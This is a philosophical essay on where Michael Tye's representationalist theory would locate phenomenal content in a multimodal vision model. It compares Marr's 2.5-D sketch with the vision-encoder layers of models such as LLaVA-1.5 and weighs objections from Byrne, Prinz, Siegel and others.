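# Where Tye's theory would place phenomenal content in a vision model

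## Tye's claim, Marr's stages of vision and the parts of a vision model

Michael Tye is a British philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin and a leading defender of representationalism, the view that what an experience is like depends on what it represents. Seeing a ripe tomato feels different from seeing a lime, and philosophers call the way an experience feels its phenomenal character. Tye (2007), in *Philosophical Problems of Consciousness*, says that perceptual experiences, bodily sensations, emotions and moods all have phenomenal character. On Tye's theory, seeing the tomato feels as it does because the experience represents a bulging red surface at a certain place, and any two experiences that represent all the same things of this kind must feel the same. Phenomenal content is the part of what an experience represents that determines what the experience is like.

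Many mental states represent something without feeling like anything, so Tye has to say which representations carry phenomenal content. He answers on pages 137–142 of *Ten Problems of Consciousness* (1995), which Frankish (2005) reprints with some cuts in *Consciousness*. Tye divides the mind into sensory modules and a cognitive system. A sensory module is a specialised system that turns input from a sense organ into representations for the rest of the mind. The cognitive system forms beliefs and desires, reasons and applies concepts. Tye holds that experience arises where the modules pass their outputs to the cognitive system. He excludes the earlier representations inside a module, which the module needs to build its output but which are not themselves sensory. He also excludes beliefs, because they lie within the cognitive system, and accepts that no belief has any phenomenal character.

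Tye's theory implies that representations inside a module are not conscious, however rich they are. Block (2008), in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, treats whether they are conscious as an open question that is hard to test, because people's reports of their experience depend on cognitive machinery outside the module. Tye's theory also rules out phenomenal content in any layer of a vision model that only later visual processing uses, even if the layer is full of suitable information.

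Tye holds that phenomenal character is identical to Poised, Abstract, Nonconceptual, Intentional Content, or PANIC. Suppose someone is looking at a red mug on a table. The content of her experience is *poised* if it is ready to affect her beliefs and desires directly, so that she will come to believe a mug is there if she attends and has the concept. It is *abstract* because it includes no particular object, so she could have the same experience with another mug from the same batch, or while hallucinating one. It is *nonconceptual* because she need not have concepts for the features it represents. It is *intentional* because it is about something. As Tye puts it in *Nonconceptual Content, Richness, and Fineness of Grain*, her experience is accurate if the world is the way it looks to her and inaccurate if it isn't.

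Tye's main argument that phenomenal content is nonconceptual concerns colour. By some estimates, people can tell apart about ten million shades, while one dictionary of colour contains 7,056 samples and 4,000 names. Tye holds that having a concept requires at least a stored representation in memory, and nobody can store one for every shade. Yet two similar reds look different even to someone who could not pick out either of them the next day. Tye concludes that people can experience shades for which they have no concepts.

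Calling content "intentional" requires a theory of what makes a state represent one thing and not another. Macpherson (2006) gives Tye's definition in *Ambiguous Figures and the Content of Experience*: a state represents that P if, in optimal conditions, the state occurs in the creature when and only when P is the case, and because P is the case. In fog or bad light the state may occur without P, and then it misrepresents. So, as Tye says, philosophers cannot work out which features vision represents without empirical evidence. He calls the features in the outputs of a creature's sensory modules observational features, and he conjectures that for human vision they include being an edge, being a corner, being square and being a particular shade of red. Being a tiger is probably not among them, since some other creature might look exactly like a tiger. The same reasoning would exclude being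 a mug, because a solid plaster replica can look just like one from the front.

### Marr's three stages

The best-known account of what the human visual module puts out comes from David Marr (1945–1980), who worked at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and whose book *Vision* appeared in 1982. Egan uses Marr's theory to explain the computational approach to sight in general in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Vision*, but notes that later researchers have challenged the theory's details. In Marr's theory, the visual system starts from the image on the retina, which is in effect a grid of light intensities, and computes three representations from it in turn. The mug on the table can serve as an example again, this time with a white stripe painted round the middle.

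The *primal sketch* represents how light intensity changes across the image. For the mug, it contains lines along the rim, down both sides and round the handle, as well as along the border of the mug's shadow on the table and the two edges of the painted stripe. Nothing in the sketch distinguishes lines that mark an object's boundary from lines that don't. Egan points out that a change in lighting or in a surface's reflectance can produce a sharp change in intensity, just as an object's boundary can. The viewpoint is strictly the viewer's, because every position in the sketch is a position in the image.

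Several processes then work on the primal sketch in parallel. One computes depth from the small differences between the two eyes' images, another computes shape from shading, and another recovers three-dimensional structure from motion. (Marr also calls these processes modules, but Tye's visual module would contain all of them.) Their results go into the *2.5-D sketch*, which represents the depth and orientation of visible surfaces relative to the viewer. Researchers usually describe orientation by the surface normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface at a point.

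Suppose the mug has a radius of 4 cm and the viewer looks at it level, from far enough away that the lines of sight are nearly parallel. Along the mug's midline, the surface normal points straight at the viewer. To either side, it turns away by an angle whose sine is the distance from the midline divided by the radius. The angle is 30 degrees at 2 cm from the midline and 90 degrees at the silhouette, where the surface is 4 cm farther away than at the midline. The edges of the painted stripe, which were as prominent as the rim in the primal sketch, don't affect these values. The far side of the mug is missing from this representation, which is still viewer-centred, meaning that it describes things relative to the observer's position. If the viewer steps closer, the depths shrink, and if she walks round the table, the handle swings into profile and then out of sight.

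The last of Marr's representations, the *3-D model*, is object-centred. It describes the mug relative to the mug's own axes, as an upright hollow cylinder with a curved handle fixed to its side. The description now includes the far side and stays the same as the viewer moves, which is why it suits recognition. In *The Phenomenal Content of Experience*, Raftopoulos and Müller class Marr's 3-D objects as viewpoint-independent. To recognise the mug, the visual system compares what is in view with a catalogue of object types in long-term memory. Egan warns that Marr gave little or no detail about the procedures involved in this late part of the theory.

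Egan also reports that Marr puts the border between early and late vision at the 2.5-D sketch. Early vision, which produces the sketch, is encapsulated, meaning that the viewer's beliefs cannot affect its processing. Knowledge about objects affects processing only after the sketch is produced. Marr's early vision is thus a specialised system whose final product is a description of surfaces for other systems to use, and it clearly resembles Tye's sensory module.

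### How much of the match is Tye's own

Tye had already used Marr's 2.5-D sketch in his earlier book *The Imagery Debate* (1991), as a model for the format of mental images. A mental image is, for example, the picture one forms of an absent friend's face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* lists the book among the sophisticated defences of the view that such images are in some way picture-like. Tye proposed that an image is an array in which each cell corresponds to a line of sight and holds symbols for the features of the patch of surface along that line. The array comes with a sentence-like interpretation, for example that the whole represents a face or a mug. Tye was therefore already separating the description of surfaces from the label for the kind of thing they belong to.

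Tye's debt to Marr is harder to establish in *Ten Problems*. Where he states the PANIC theory, Tye identifies sensory outputs by their role, as whatever the modules deliver to the cognitive system. Marr's name does not appear in the version that Frankish reprints, but several passages have been cut from that version, so his absence is weak evidence. Three features of the text fit the 2.5-D sketch. Tye calls the output representations "maplike", which seems to derive from the 1991 array. He says that experiences represent a surface or an internal region as having certain features at certain locations. He also says, in a discussion of pain about twenty pages earlier, that the visual system builds up representations of external surfaces mechanically and without concepts.

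However, Tye's observational features do not exactly match the contents of Marr's 2.5-D sketch, which Egan lists as depth and surface orientation. Tye's conjectured list includes a specific shade of red, as well as squareness, which is a property of a whole shape and not of a patch of surface. He also insists that empirical research must settle the list. Tye probably took the level and the format from work like Marr's without committing the PANIC theory to the exact contents of Marr's sketch. Equating phenomenal content with the content of the 2.5-D sketch is therefore an interpretation of Tye's theory. It is useful because it turns a philosophical role into something measurable, but evidence against the sketch would not by itself refute Tye.

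Ray Jackendoff and Jesse Prinz, among others, have their own reasons for tying experience to this stage of vision, and both place consciousness at an intermediate level. Raftopoulos and Müller argue from brain mechanisms. They define nonconceptual content as whatever encapsulated visual processes retrieve from a scene, and they count the part that is available to awareness as phenomenal. For the timing, they draw on the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, who argues that the 2.5-D description of surfaces emerges once signals begin to circulate among the visual areas, before higher cognitive areas become involved. But their list of phenomenal contents includes much more than depth and orientation. It also covers motion, size, colour, the persistence of objects and even functional properties. They exclude three-dimensional object shape because, they argue, knowledge influences how vision extracts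 it, though they note that Christopher Peacocke and José Luis Bermúdez include it.

Tye's later books keep the claim in outline but change parts of the surrounding theory. He expanded and clarified the theory in *Consciousness, Color and Content* (2000). In *Consciousness Revisited* (2009), he argued that phenomenal character consists in the represented qualities themselves and is not a property of the experience. Since 2021, he has combined PANIC with a form of panpsychism. According to Closer to Truth's *Tye's Irreducible Consciousness*, a summary that Tye checked in May 2025, he describes his present view as "my original PANIC theory with the addition of consciousness*", where the starred word names a basic, contentless ingredient of reality.

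### A photograph's path through a multimodal model

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. Many such models have three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, is much less capable than current systems, but its simple, public design makes it a good example. Suppose a user gives it a photograph of the mug and asks what is on the table.

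The photograph goes first to the vision encoder, a network that turns an image into vectors, or lists of numbers, for other systems to use. The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 is a vision transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2020. It resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. One patch might show a piece of the mug's rim with some wall behind it. Each patch consists of 588 numbers, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The encoder multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to get a vector of 1,024 numbers, then adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position in the grid. The result is an image token, a vector that represents one patch inside a transformer.

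The tokens then pass through 24 layers with the same structure. Each layer begins with a step called attention, in which every token receives a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The weights depend on how well the tokens' vectors match one another under learned transformations. A small network then processes each token separately. At both steps the layer adds its result to the existing vector, so a token keeps its identity from layer to layer while its contents change. The token that began as a bit of rim might carry information about the curve of the whole mug by the tenth layer, and about the fact that mugs belong in kitchens by the twentieth. It may not, because engineers fix the number of layers and the training task, but training determines what information the tokens carry at each layer.

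Marr assigned each of his stages a job and asked what computation would do it, but nobody assigns any layer of a vision transformer the job of representing depth or surface orientation. LLaVA-1.5's encoder comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match photographs with their captions, and captions rarely describe which way a surface faces. If such a network contains something like a 2.5-D sketch, it developed because it helped with another task.

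The encoder's tokens go to the connector, a small network that converts them into inputs for the language model. In LLaVA-1.5 the connector has two layers and converts each token separately from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, the width the language model requires. All 576 image tokens then enter the language model as a sequence, along with the question's text tokens. The smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 has a language model of 32 layers, in which attention lets the text tokens take in information from the image tokens. At the end, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. It uses these probabilities to generate, token by token, the answer that there is a red mug on the table.

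### What there is to find

To apply Tye's theory to a vision model, we need to identify which of its internal states, if any, play the role that Tye gives to the outputs of sensory modules. On Marr's account of human vision, the 2.5-D sketch is both the final product of early vision and a description of surfaces that does not include what kinds of things they belong to. In an artificial model, different states may have these two properties. The encoder's last layer is its output, but training on captions encourages it to carry information about what kind of thing is present. A middle layer may hold cleaner information about the depth, orientation, colour and shape of what is visible, but that information may never reach the language model directly. The early layers of the language model are another candidate. Encoder-free models process patches and text in one network, so they have no built-in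 boundary between vision and language. Choosing among these places requires both measurements and criteria from Tye's theory for what counts as a sensory output.

Finding content of the right sort at the right stage would not establish that the model is conscious. Tye's theory also requires that the content be poised to affect beliefs and desires, and it is disputed whether a language model has any, or only something that resembles them in its outputs.

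The theory may also be false. Macpherson objects to it using a figure that Ernst Mach described in 1897, a square standing on one corner. People can see it as an upright diamond or as a tilted square, and their experience changes when they switch. Macpherson argues that no difference in nonconceptual content can account for this change. If so, such content does not fix phenomenal character. A more general worry applies to any theory that defines consciousness by the role a state plays. Tye (2007) retells Ned Block's thought experiment in which a billion people with two-way radios reproduce the causal organisation of a human brain and control an artificial body. Most readers doubt that this system feels anything, although it contains a counterpart of every sensory output in the brain it copies.

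Tye's position has also changed. In 1995 it was enough for a content to be ready for use by the cognitive system. On his later view, as Closer to Truth summarises it, a state is conscious only if it is in a global workspace, whose contents many brain systems can use at once. A state in a vision model could meet the 1995 condition without meeting the later one.

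## What fixes the level: four marks of a sensory output

The pages of *Ten Problems* that Frankish reprints contain four marks for recognising the sensory outputs of a vision model, though Tye does not present them as a checklist. A sensory output lies between a module and the cognitive system, and it has a maplike format. It represents the features that it tracks in optimal conditions, and its subject need not have concepts that match those features.

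The marks overlap with the four parts of PANIC but don't match them one to one. Position and format both come from Tye's explanation of "poised", tracking explains how a state comes to be about anything, and the absence of matching concepts is what he means by "nonconceptual". Abstractness is not one of the marks because it doesn't help to find a level in a network that processes one image at a time. Two mugs that produce identical images will produce identical vectors at every layer, so no layer represents one particular mug.

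### How the marks come apart

The four marks are logically independent, and a model could easily have some without the rest. Tye writes as if they go together, and perhaps they do in human vision.

Position depends on what produces a state and what can use it. Tye requires only that a sensory output stand ready to affect beliefs and desires, not that it actually affect them. An experiment George Sperling published in 1960 illustrates the difference. As Tye describes it, Sperling showed people twelve letters, in three rows of four, for 50 milliseconds. When he asked for all the letters, people could name at most a third of them. When he instead played a tone just after the letters vanished, whose pitch indicated which row to report, people typically got at least three of the four letters right. Since they didn't know in advance which row they would have to report, the shapes in every row must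 still have been available. Tye takes the fading trace of the letters to be part of how the display looks to people, even though they never report most of it. By the same reasoning, a state in a multimodal model could have the right position even if the language model doesn't use it to answer a particular question.

A state could also have the right position but none of the other three marks. For example, a faulty module might send the sentence "a tiger is here" to the cognitive system at random moments. The sentence would go straight to where beliefs form, but it wouldn't be a map, it wouldn't track tigers, and only someone with the concept of a tiger could understand it.

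Tye doesn't define "maplike". The natural reading is that parts of the representation stand for parts of the scene and are arranged in a corresponding way. Covering the left half of a street map hides the left half of the town, which isn't true of a sentence describing the town. An architect who pictures the floor plan of an unbuilt house has a maplike representation, but it comes from her own thinking rather than a sensory module, it tracks nothing, and she needs the concept of a kitchen to mark one room as the kitchen.

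Under Tye's definition of representation, a state represents a feature by tracking it. A good birdwatcher's belief that there is a chiffchaff in the hedge may easily meet this condition, but it is still a belief, so it lies inside the cognitive system. It probably has the structure of a sentence, and she couldn't have it without the concept of a chiffchaff.

The remaining mark is that the content is nonconceptual, meaning that the subject need not have the concepts used to specify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) opens with the standard definition, which also uses the words "need not". Someone who has the concept of a square can therefore still see squares nonconceptually, provided she would have seen them the same way without it.

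An assumption built into vision can satisfy this condition without satisfying the other three. Raftopoulos and Müller point out that early vision relies on general assumptions about the world, which are available only for processing the image. One is that light comes from above, which helps the visual system work out shape from shading. A person's visual system can make this assumption even if she lacks the concept of a light source. But the assumption never leaves the module, isn't a map, and doesn't track the direction of the light, since it stays the same when a lamp on the floor lights the room from below.

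It is less clear what it means to have a concept. Tye requires a stored representation that its owner can activate and apply to sensory input. Byrne (2021), in *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*, warns that the phrase "having the concept dog" may mislead. It seems to describe a relation to a particular item, but it could be an idiom like "for Jerry's sake", which doesn't commit the speaker to the existence of sakes. If it is an idiom, saying that someone has the concept may only mean that she can think about dogs. Researchers can test a network for the first kind of concept possession by looking for a stored vector that responds to dogs, but it is much harder to establish that the network has thoughts about dogs.

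### Why there is no a priori answer

The marks specify what kind of state to look for but not which features it will represent. Tye says that "there is no a priori answer" to which features these are, so research has to establish what is observational for a given creature.

Observational features can differ between the senses of a single creature as well as between creatures, because a module's output depends on its input and on how the module works. Colour, for example, is plausibly observational for human vision but not for touch. Tye conjectures that being square is observational for creatures with sensory equipment like ours, and he says it need not be for others.

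The 2.5-D sketch is therefore an empirical conjecture about human beings. Tye's theory does not imply that every system with sensory outputs must represent the depth and orientation of surfaces. A system that works from laser range-finding might represent very precise depth and no colour, and one that learned from satellite photographs might represent types of ground cover but never the tilt of a surface. It still makes sense to start by looking for something like the sketch in a model that learned from ordinary photographs, since these show the sorts of scene human vision deals with. But if researchers found nothing like it, they could not conclude that the model has no sensory outputs, because its outputs might represent other features.

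Tye illustrates how far observational features could vary by imagining aliens with microscope eyes, whose visual states are tuned to the genetic essence of tigers. Suppose an alien and a human look at a tiger and then at a creature with quite different genes that looks exactly like a tiger to us. The human visual module produces the same output both times because the human eye can't detect the difference. The alien's eyes can, so its visual module produces a different state for each animal. The alien doesn't need to infer anything or know what a gene is. In optimal conditions, one of its sensory states occurs when and only when a tiger is there, so being a tiger is an observational feature for the alien. Since Tye identifies phenomenal character with content, he concludes that seeing a tiger is very different for the alien from what it is for us. He adds that we can't think what it is like,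 because we lack the right sensory perspective.

So Tye does not object in principle to a sensory state that represents membership of a biological kind. Human vision lacks such states because the information that reaches it is insufficient.

### Tigers and image classifiers

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the version researchers have most often used to train image classifiers has 1,000 classes, including tigers. A typical classifier turns a photograph into a vector through many layers of processing. It compares this vector with 1,000 stored vectors, one for each class, and picks the label with the highest score. Is being a tiger an observational feature for such a network?

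There is a reasonable case that being a tiger is an observational feature for an image classifier. On photographs like those it learned from, a good classifier nearly always gives "tiger" its highest score when the picture contains a tiger, and rarely does otherwise. The tiger causes the high score, because training adjusted the network until pictures of tigers had this effect. This is close to what Tye means by tracking. Even if human vision doesn't represent tigers, a classifier could, because Tye expects observational features to vary with a system's equipment.

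But the network resembles us here more than it resembles the aliens, who are better at telling tigers from look-alikes because their eyes take in more. If a tiger and a look-alike produce the same image, x, then the network computes the same state, f(x), for both. Training on labels can't change this, because it teaches the network which images go with the word "tiger" without adding anything to the images.

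A look-alike can be in view when nothing is wrong with the light, the distance or the camera. This counts against defending the network by saying that look-alikes, like fog, make conditions less than optimal. That defense would also imply that human vision represents tigers, since as far as anyone knows the world contains no perfect look-alikes, and Tye rejects that conclusion.

The argument from look-alikes may rule out too much. A flat print of a mug, at the right size and in the right light, can produce the same image as a real mug, so by the same reasoning a network that receives single photographs could never represent depth. To avoid this result, one has to exclude flat prints from the optimal conditions without also excluding the false tigers. The most promising reason for treating them differently is that another photograph, taken a step to one side, would distinguish the mug from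 the print, whereas no ordinary photograph from any position would distinguish a perfect false tiger from a real one. This seems a fair way to separate the cases, but it adds to what Tye says.

Another argument against counting tigers as observational is that labelling is classification. The classifier's stored vector for "tiger" looks very much like Tye's minimum for a concept, which is a stored representation that a system applies to its input. If so, the label results from applying a concept and comes too late to be a sensory output. I think this is right about the label, but it leaves open whether tigers are observational. The last step only compares vectors, so the vector that reaches it must already differ between tigers and lions in some usable way.

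The other marks count against the label too. A single word for a whole photograph is not a map, although some networks label every pixel and so do produce a map. A classifier that only prints labels has no cognitive system to supply, so none of its states has the right position. The question about tigers arises only when the network provides vision for a larger system.

To tell whether the state tracks tigers or only their appearance, researchers would need pictures of things that look like tigers but aren't, such as lifelike models and lions with painted stripes, and pictures of tigers with unusual coats. If the state occurs whenever the stripes and build are present, it tracks an appearance. It would also help to know whether a network that never received the label "tiger" develops a similar state, because then the label could not have produced it. For now, the best answer seems to be that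 being a tiger is not observational for an image classifier, but looking like one might be. That would already depart from Tye's conjectured list for humans, though philosophers disagree about whether human experience also represents kinds.

### Content or processing

Raftopoulos and Müller identify nonconceptual content by the mechanisms that deliver it. They hold that content is nonconceptual exactly when those mechanisms are cognitively impenetrable (that is, encapsulated). Philosophers often rely instead on introspection, on asking what someone could perceive without certain concepts, or on asking what language has no words for. Raftopoulos and Müller distrust all of these methods, partly because the experiences that people can report already involve concepts.

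They defend the rule with an example from Marr. Zero-crossings are points that early vision computes to locate sharp changes in brightness. José Luis Bermúdez had held that their content is nonconceptual because the concepts needed to describe it are obscure. Raftopoulos and Müller ask us to imagine a future civilisation whose language has a word for zero-crossings. It would be strange if the content of early vision became conceptual because a language gained a word. Their own rule avoids this consequence because the mechanisms would be unchanged.

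They say they agree with Tye's notion of nonconceptual content, but his treatment of pain suggests a difference. In other pages that Frankish reprints, Tye discusses an experiment in which joggers ran faster through pleasant woodland than on a track, apparently because they felt less pain. He explains this with the gate control theory, on which higher brain centres can partly close a gate in the spinal cord and so let through less information about bodily damage. Tye says that this kind of cognitive influence presents "no real difficulty" for his view, since a person still needs no concepts to feel the pain. If the rule were applied strictly, the influence would make the content of the pain at least partly conceptual.

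The two positions may be closer than that, because Raftopoulos and Müller allow that a person's aims affect where she directs her attention, as long as what she perceives there depends only on what is there. One could say that the gate, too, controls how much information arrives and not what it is about. But the amount affects how pain feels, so the comparison with attention holds only in part.

Taken literally, the rule has the odd consequence that even the label "tiger" is nonconceptual in most image classifiers. Processing in these networks runs in one direction, so later layers cannot affect earlier ones while the network handles a photograph, and every layer is closed to influence from above. Raftopoulos and Müller avoid this result by counting object recognition as cognition, because it uses stored knowledge of specific objects and not just general assumptions about light and surfaces.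 A classifier's weights clearly contain knowledge of specific objects.

With that answer, though, the rule contains two conditions. Nothing outside the mechanism may influence it, and the mechanism itself may not draw on knowledge of particular kinds of thing. Raftopoulos and Müller think both conditions put the boundary in human vision at the 2.5-D sketch, though how far human vision is encapsulated is disputed. In a network, knowledge of kinds might build up gradually from layer to layer without any influence from above, and then only the second condition could set the boundary.

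This is part of a wider dispute about whether to define the level by its content or by its place in processing. Tye's text supports starting with processing, since the features that count are whichever ones the outputs represent. Processing isn't enough by itself, though, as the faulty module with its random sentence shows. Defining the level by content also has some support, since Tye identifies phenomenal character with a kind of content, and it is fairly easy to test whether a layer contains surface information. It therefore makes sense to use position to find the candidates and then to ask what they represent and in what format.

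### Byrne's objection

The MIT philosopher Alex Byrne agrees with much of what Tye says about consciousness but objects to how the PANIC theory uses nonconceptual content. Tye says that phenomenal character is a kind of content, so "nonconceptual" ought to describe the content itself, but on the usual definition it describes someone's relation to the content.

Suppose Ann sees a pentagonal tile but has no concept of a pentagon, while Bob has the concept and believes that the tile is pentagonal. On the usual definition of nonconceptual content, Ann's experience and Bob's belief could represent exactly the same thing. We would call the content nonconceptual in her case only because she can see the tile without having the concept. If so, "nonconceptual" doesn't pick out a special kind of content, and it can't explain why her experience has a phenomenal character and his belief does not.

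Tye (2003), in *The Panic Theory*, replied to Byrne directly, but his best answer is in the later essay on richness and fineness of grain. There he accepts that the usual definition fails to separate two kinds of content and proposes a stronger notion, robustly nonconceptual content. Two thoughts about the same thing can differ in content because they involve different ways of thinking about it. Coriander and cilantro are the same plant, but someone can think that coriander is a spice without thinking that cilantro is. Tye says the contents of experience are coarser than this. They are possible states of affairs made up of properties and relations, such as a surface of a certain shade of red being at a certain distance and angle in front of the viewer. Two experiences that represent the same properties in the same arrangement therefore have the same content.

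This makes "nonconceptual" a description of content and answers the objection as far as the definition goes, but it is little help in finding a level in a vision encoder. An encoder that receives only the photograph produces the same vectors whether the user's question calls the herb coriander or cilantro, so its content is coarse in Tye's sense at every layer, including any layer that carries information about the kind of herb. The new notion separates vision from thought, but only position and tracking can separate surface information from category information within the encoder.

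### Is "cognitive system" circular?

Tye's definitions can seem circular. He defines sensory outputs by the cognitive system that receives them, and the cognitive system by its concepts and beliefs. But concepts are the components of thoughts and beliefs, and beliefs are states of the cognitive system. This causes little trouble with humans, because we already know that they have beliefs. With a multimodal model, people can use the same definitions to place the sensory outputs differently. Someone who regards the whole language model as the cognitive system will say that the connector delivers them, while someone who thinks cognition begins halfway through the vision encoder may choose a layer there.

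The best reply is to identify the cognitive system without mentioning modules or their outputs. Bermúdez and Macpherson, in *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience*, discuss Gareth Evans's suggestion that sensory input becomes experience only when it serves a "thinking, concept-applying, and reasoning system". Evans also proposed a condition on having concepts, the Generality Constraint. As Tye states it, a thinker can think any thought that can be formed from her concepts, leaving aside limits of memory and attention. Someone who can think that the mug is red and that the door is green must also be able to think that the mug is green and that the door is red. A researcher could look for the part of a model that recombines its materials in this general way and then trace what feeds into it.

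Tye notes that not everyone accepts the constraint. Bermúdez and Macpherson go further and deny that only creatures with the kind of system Evans describes can have experiences. If a creature without any concepts can have experiences, the position of a sensory output can't depend on the creature having such a system, and the mark would need a different definition.

Another reply is that the circle is harmless. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, expect to define many such states together, as one might define "buyer" and "seller" together. But this reply may weaken Tye's position. *The Psychofunctionalist Argument Against Nonconceptualism* starts from the same holism. It adds the hypothesis, defended by Melvyn Goodale and David Milner, that the brain has one visual stream for guiding action and another for recognising things, and it concludes that conscious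 visual experiences are conceptual states. If links with recognition and reasoning help to make a state an experience, it is harder to maintain that a creature without concepts could be in the same state. Tye's defenders would do better to identify the cognitive system by an independent test.

Even a good test will leave borderline cases. A language model can recombine words very freely, yet people still disagree about whether it believes anything. *4. The Negative Semantic Argument (2020)*, a blog post that defends a global-workspace theory of consciousness, discusses the similar problem of how closely another creature's system for broadcasting information must resemble ours. It argues that any cut-off would be "a stipulation, not a discovery", and that this is harmless because there is no extra property whose presence is in doubt. A follower of Tye could say the same about the boundary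 of the cognitive system. But then two researchers who agreed about everything that happens inside a model could still disagree about which layer holds its sensory outputs, and no experiment would settle the matter.

The four marks call for different kinds of test:

| Mark | Question about a state in the model | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | What produces it, and what can use it directly? | Trace the connections, then alter the state and see whether the later system's answers change |
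| Maplike format | Do its parts stand for parts of the scene? | Change one region of the picture and see whether the matching part of the state changes |
| Tracking | Which feature does it follow in good conditions? | Vary one feature while holding the others fixed, and include look-alikes |
| No need for matching concepts | Could the model have the state without the concept? | Compare models that did and did not learn the category, or disable the part that applies it |

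## What to look for: visible surfaces or recognised kinds

Human vision is the natural guide to which features a model trained on ordinary photographs might represent, but philosophers disagree about what human visual experience represents. They accept that someone looking at a red mug experiences a curved red surface a certain distance away, but dispute whether she also experiences the object as a mug or only judges that it is one.

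*Perception and the Reach of Phenomenal Content* (Bayne, 2009) distinguishes conservatives from liberals. Conservatives hold that what it is like to see something depends only on features such as colour, shape, location and motion. Liberals hold that it also depends on kinds, such as being a tomato or a telephone. Tye is a conservative about human beings but not about every possible creature, as his example of aliens with microscope eyes shows.

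Bayne defends the liberal view but admits no sharp line separates "low-level" from "high-level" content. He also suspects the camps are partly talking past each other. Tye agrees that people see objects as coins and telescopes, and denies only that this affects what the experience is like. He concedes that in everyday speech "what it's like" may cover any conscious difference, a broader sense than his own.

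### Jackendoff, Prinz and the intermediate level

The linguist and philosopher Ray Jackendoff proposed in 1987 that consciousness occurs at an intermediate level of mental representation. Closer to Truth's *Jackendoff’s Intermediate-Level Cognitive Representations* summarises his view as saying that the format of the information matters, not its location in the brain. Jackendoff drew on Marr's account of vision, in which the intermediate level is roughly the 2.5-D sketch. He expected the same pattern in the other senses. For example, people listening to speech hear whole words and phrases in a particular voice and accent, which is more than a string of sounds but less than an abstract meaning.

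The basic argument is by elimination, as Mole (2013) explains for vision in a review of the philosopher Jesse Prinz's book *The Conscious Brain*. Scientific theories of vision include representations of isolated edges, of differences between the two eyes' images, and of shapes described from no particular viewpoint. None of these seems to match what seeing is like. People seem to see surfaces that face particular ways at various distances, which is what the 2.5-D sketch represents.

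Prinz adds evidence from the brain in the National Humanities Center's *Does Consciousness Outstrip Sensation?*. He identifies low-level vision with V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, and intermediate vision with areas V2 to V7. When two colours alternate quickly enough, people see one fused colour, but V1 still responds to the two separately. V1 also does not respond to some contours that people easily see. By contrast, many neurons in high-level areas respond in the same way whatever an object's size or position, and whether it faces left or right, although people plainly see these differences.

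Prinz's version of the theory also requires attention, a condition he had already defended in *A neurofunctional theory of visual consciousness* (2000). By attention he means the process that makes information available to working memory, the short-term store people use to hold something in mind. The information doesn't have to enter the store. Kemmerer (2015), in *Are we ever aware of concepts?*, gives the example of a tiny flash of light that someone glimpses and doesn't think about afterwards. Prinz's condition is therefore close to Tye's requirement that content be poised, and has little in common with the step called attention in a transformer.

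Prinz relies heavily on people with brain injuries. If experience depends on the intermediate areas, damage there should remove features from experience, while damage to later areas should impair recognition and leave the appearance of things alone. The main findings broadly fit this prediction:

| Site of damage | What the person loses | What usually remains |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Conscious sight in the matching part of the visual field | Sometimes, correct guesses about things the person denies seeing (blindsight) |
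| V4 and nearby areas | Colour | Shape and motion |
| MT, also called V5 | Motion | Shape and colour |
| Other intermediate areas | Visual form, so that the person can't group parts into a shape or copy a drawing (apperceptive agnosia) | Simple features such as colour |
| Later areas in the temporal lobe | Recognition of objects (associative agnosia) or of familiar people | The ability to see and describe them |
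| Parietal cortex, which helps to direct attention | Awareness of things on one side, usually the left (neglect) | Some influence of the unnoticed things on choices |

V1 seems not to fit Prinz's theory, since it is a low-level area and damage to it removes conscious sight. But V1 supplies most of the input to the intermediate areas, so damaging it would remove conscious sight even if experience depended only on later processing. Prinz cites neglect as evidence for the attention condition. Mole describes a patient who was shown two pictures of a house, one with flames coming out of a window on the left. She saw no difference between them but consistently preferred the house without flames. Her brain must have represented the fire in some way, though she wasn't conscious of it.

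Other evidence is less favourable to a theory that places experience in visual areas V2 to V4. *Seeing with profoundly deactivated mid-level visual areas* describes LG, who has a developmental disorder that impairs recognition of objects and faces. Visual stimuli strongly activated LG's V1 but strongly reduced activity in V2 to V4, and LG could still see. However, an area with reduced activity may still represent something. Critics also cite experiments in which people seem to attend to things without being conscious of them. De Brigard and Prinz review these experiments in *Attention and consciousness*.

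Mole asks whether Prinz means that being intermediate is part of what makes a representation conscious, or just that human attention happens to reach only intermediate representations. The answer matters more for artificial systems than for people. Mole thinks the theory works better on the second, weaker reading. Prinz says that consciousness exists to guide action, and that if it served theoretical reasoning we might be conscious of more abstract representations. A multimodal model mostly uses vision to answer questions. So even if Prinz is right about people, the corresponding level in a model might be more abstract than the 2.5-D sketch.

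### Siegel's pine trees and Tye's reply

Liberals usually argue by comparing two experiences that seem to differ although the surfaces in view look the same. The philosopher Susanna Siegel imagines a woman who learns to recognise pine trees. At first the pines look much like the other trees, but after some weeks they stand out at a glance. Siegel argues that the woman's visual experience has changed, and that the change is best explained by her experience now representing some of the trees as pines. Mandelbaum (2014) notes that Siegel makes a similar claim about knowing that a tree is an elm, and that this commits her to a view about how cognition interacts with perception.

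Tye replies to arguments of this type by saying that knowledge changes the low-level content of experience. Bayne quotes his discussion of how French sounds before and after someone learns it. Tye accepts that the learner hears clearer boundaries between words because the parts of the brain that handle comprehension send signals back to the parts that process sound. She also has new feelings of familiarity and different emotions and images, and she needs to concentrate less. On Tye's view, understanding causes these changes, but the meaning of the words does not become part of what her experience represents in the sense that matters for phenomenal character.

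The same reply works fairly well for the pine trees. Someone who has learned to pick out pines probably looks at different parts of a tree, groups the needles and branches differently and finds the shape familiar. A study that Bayne describes also supports this kind of feedback. People adjusted the colour of a photographed banana until it looked grey, but they made it slightly blue, and when the banana really was grey, they said it looked yellowish. Their knowledge of bananas had changed the colour they saw, and colour is a low-level feature.

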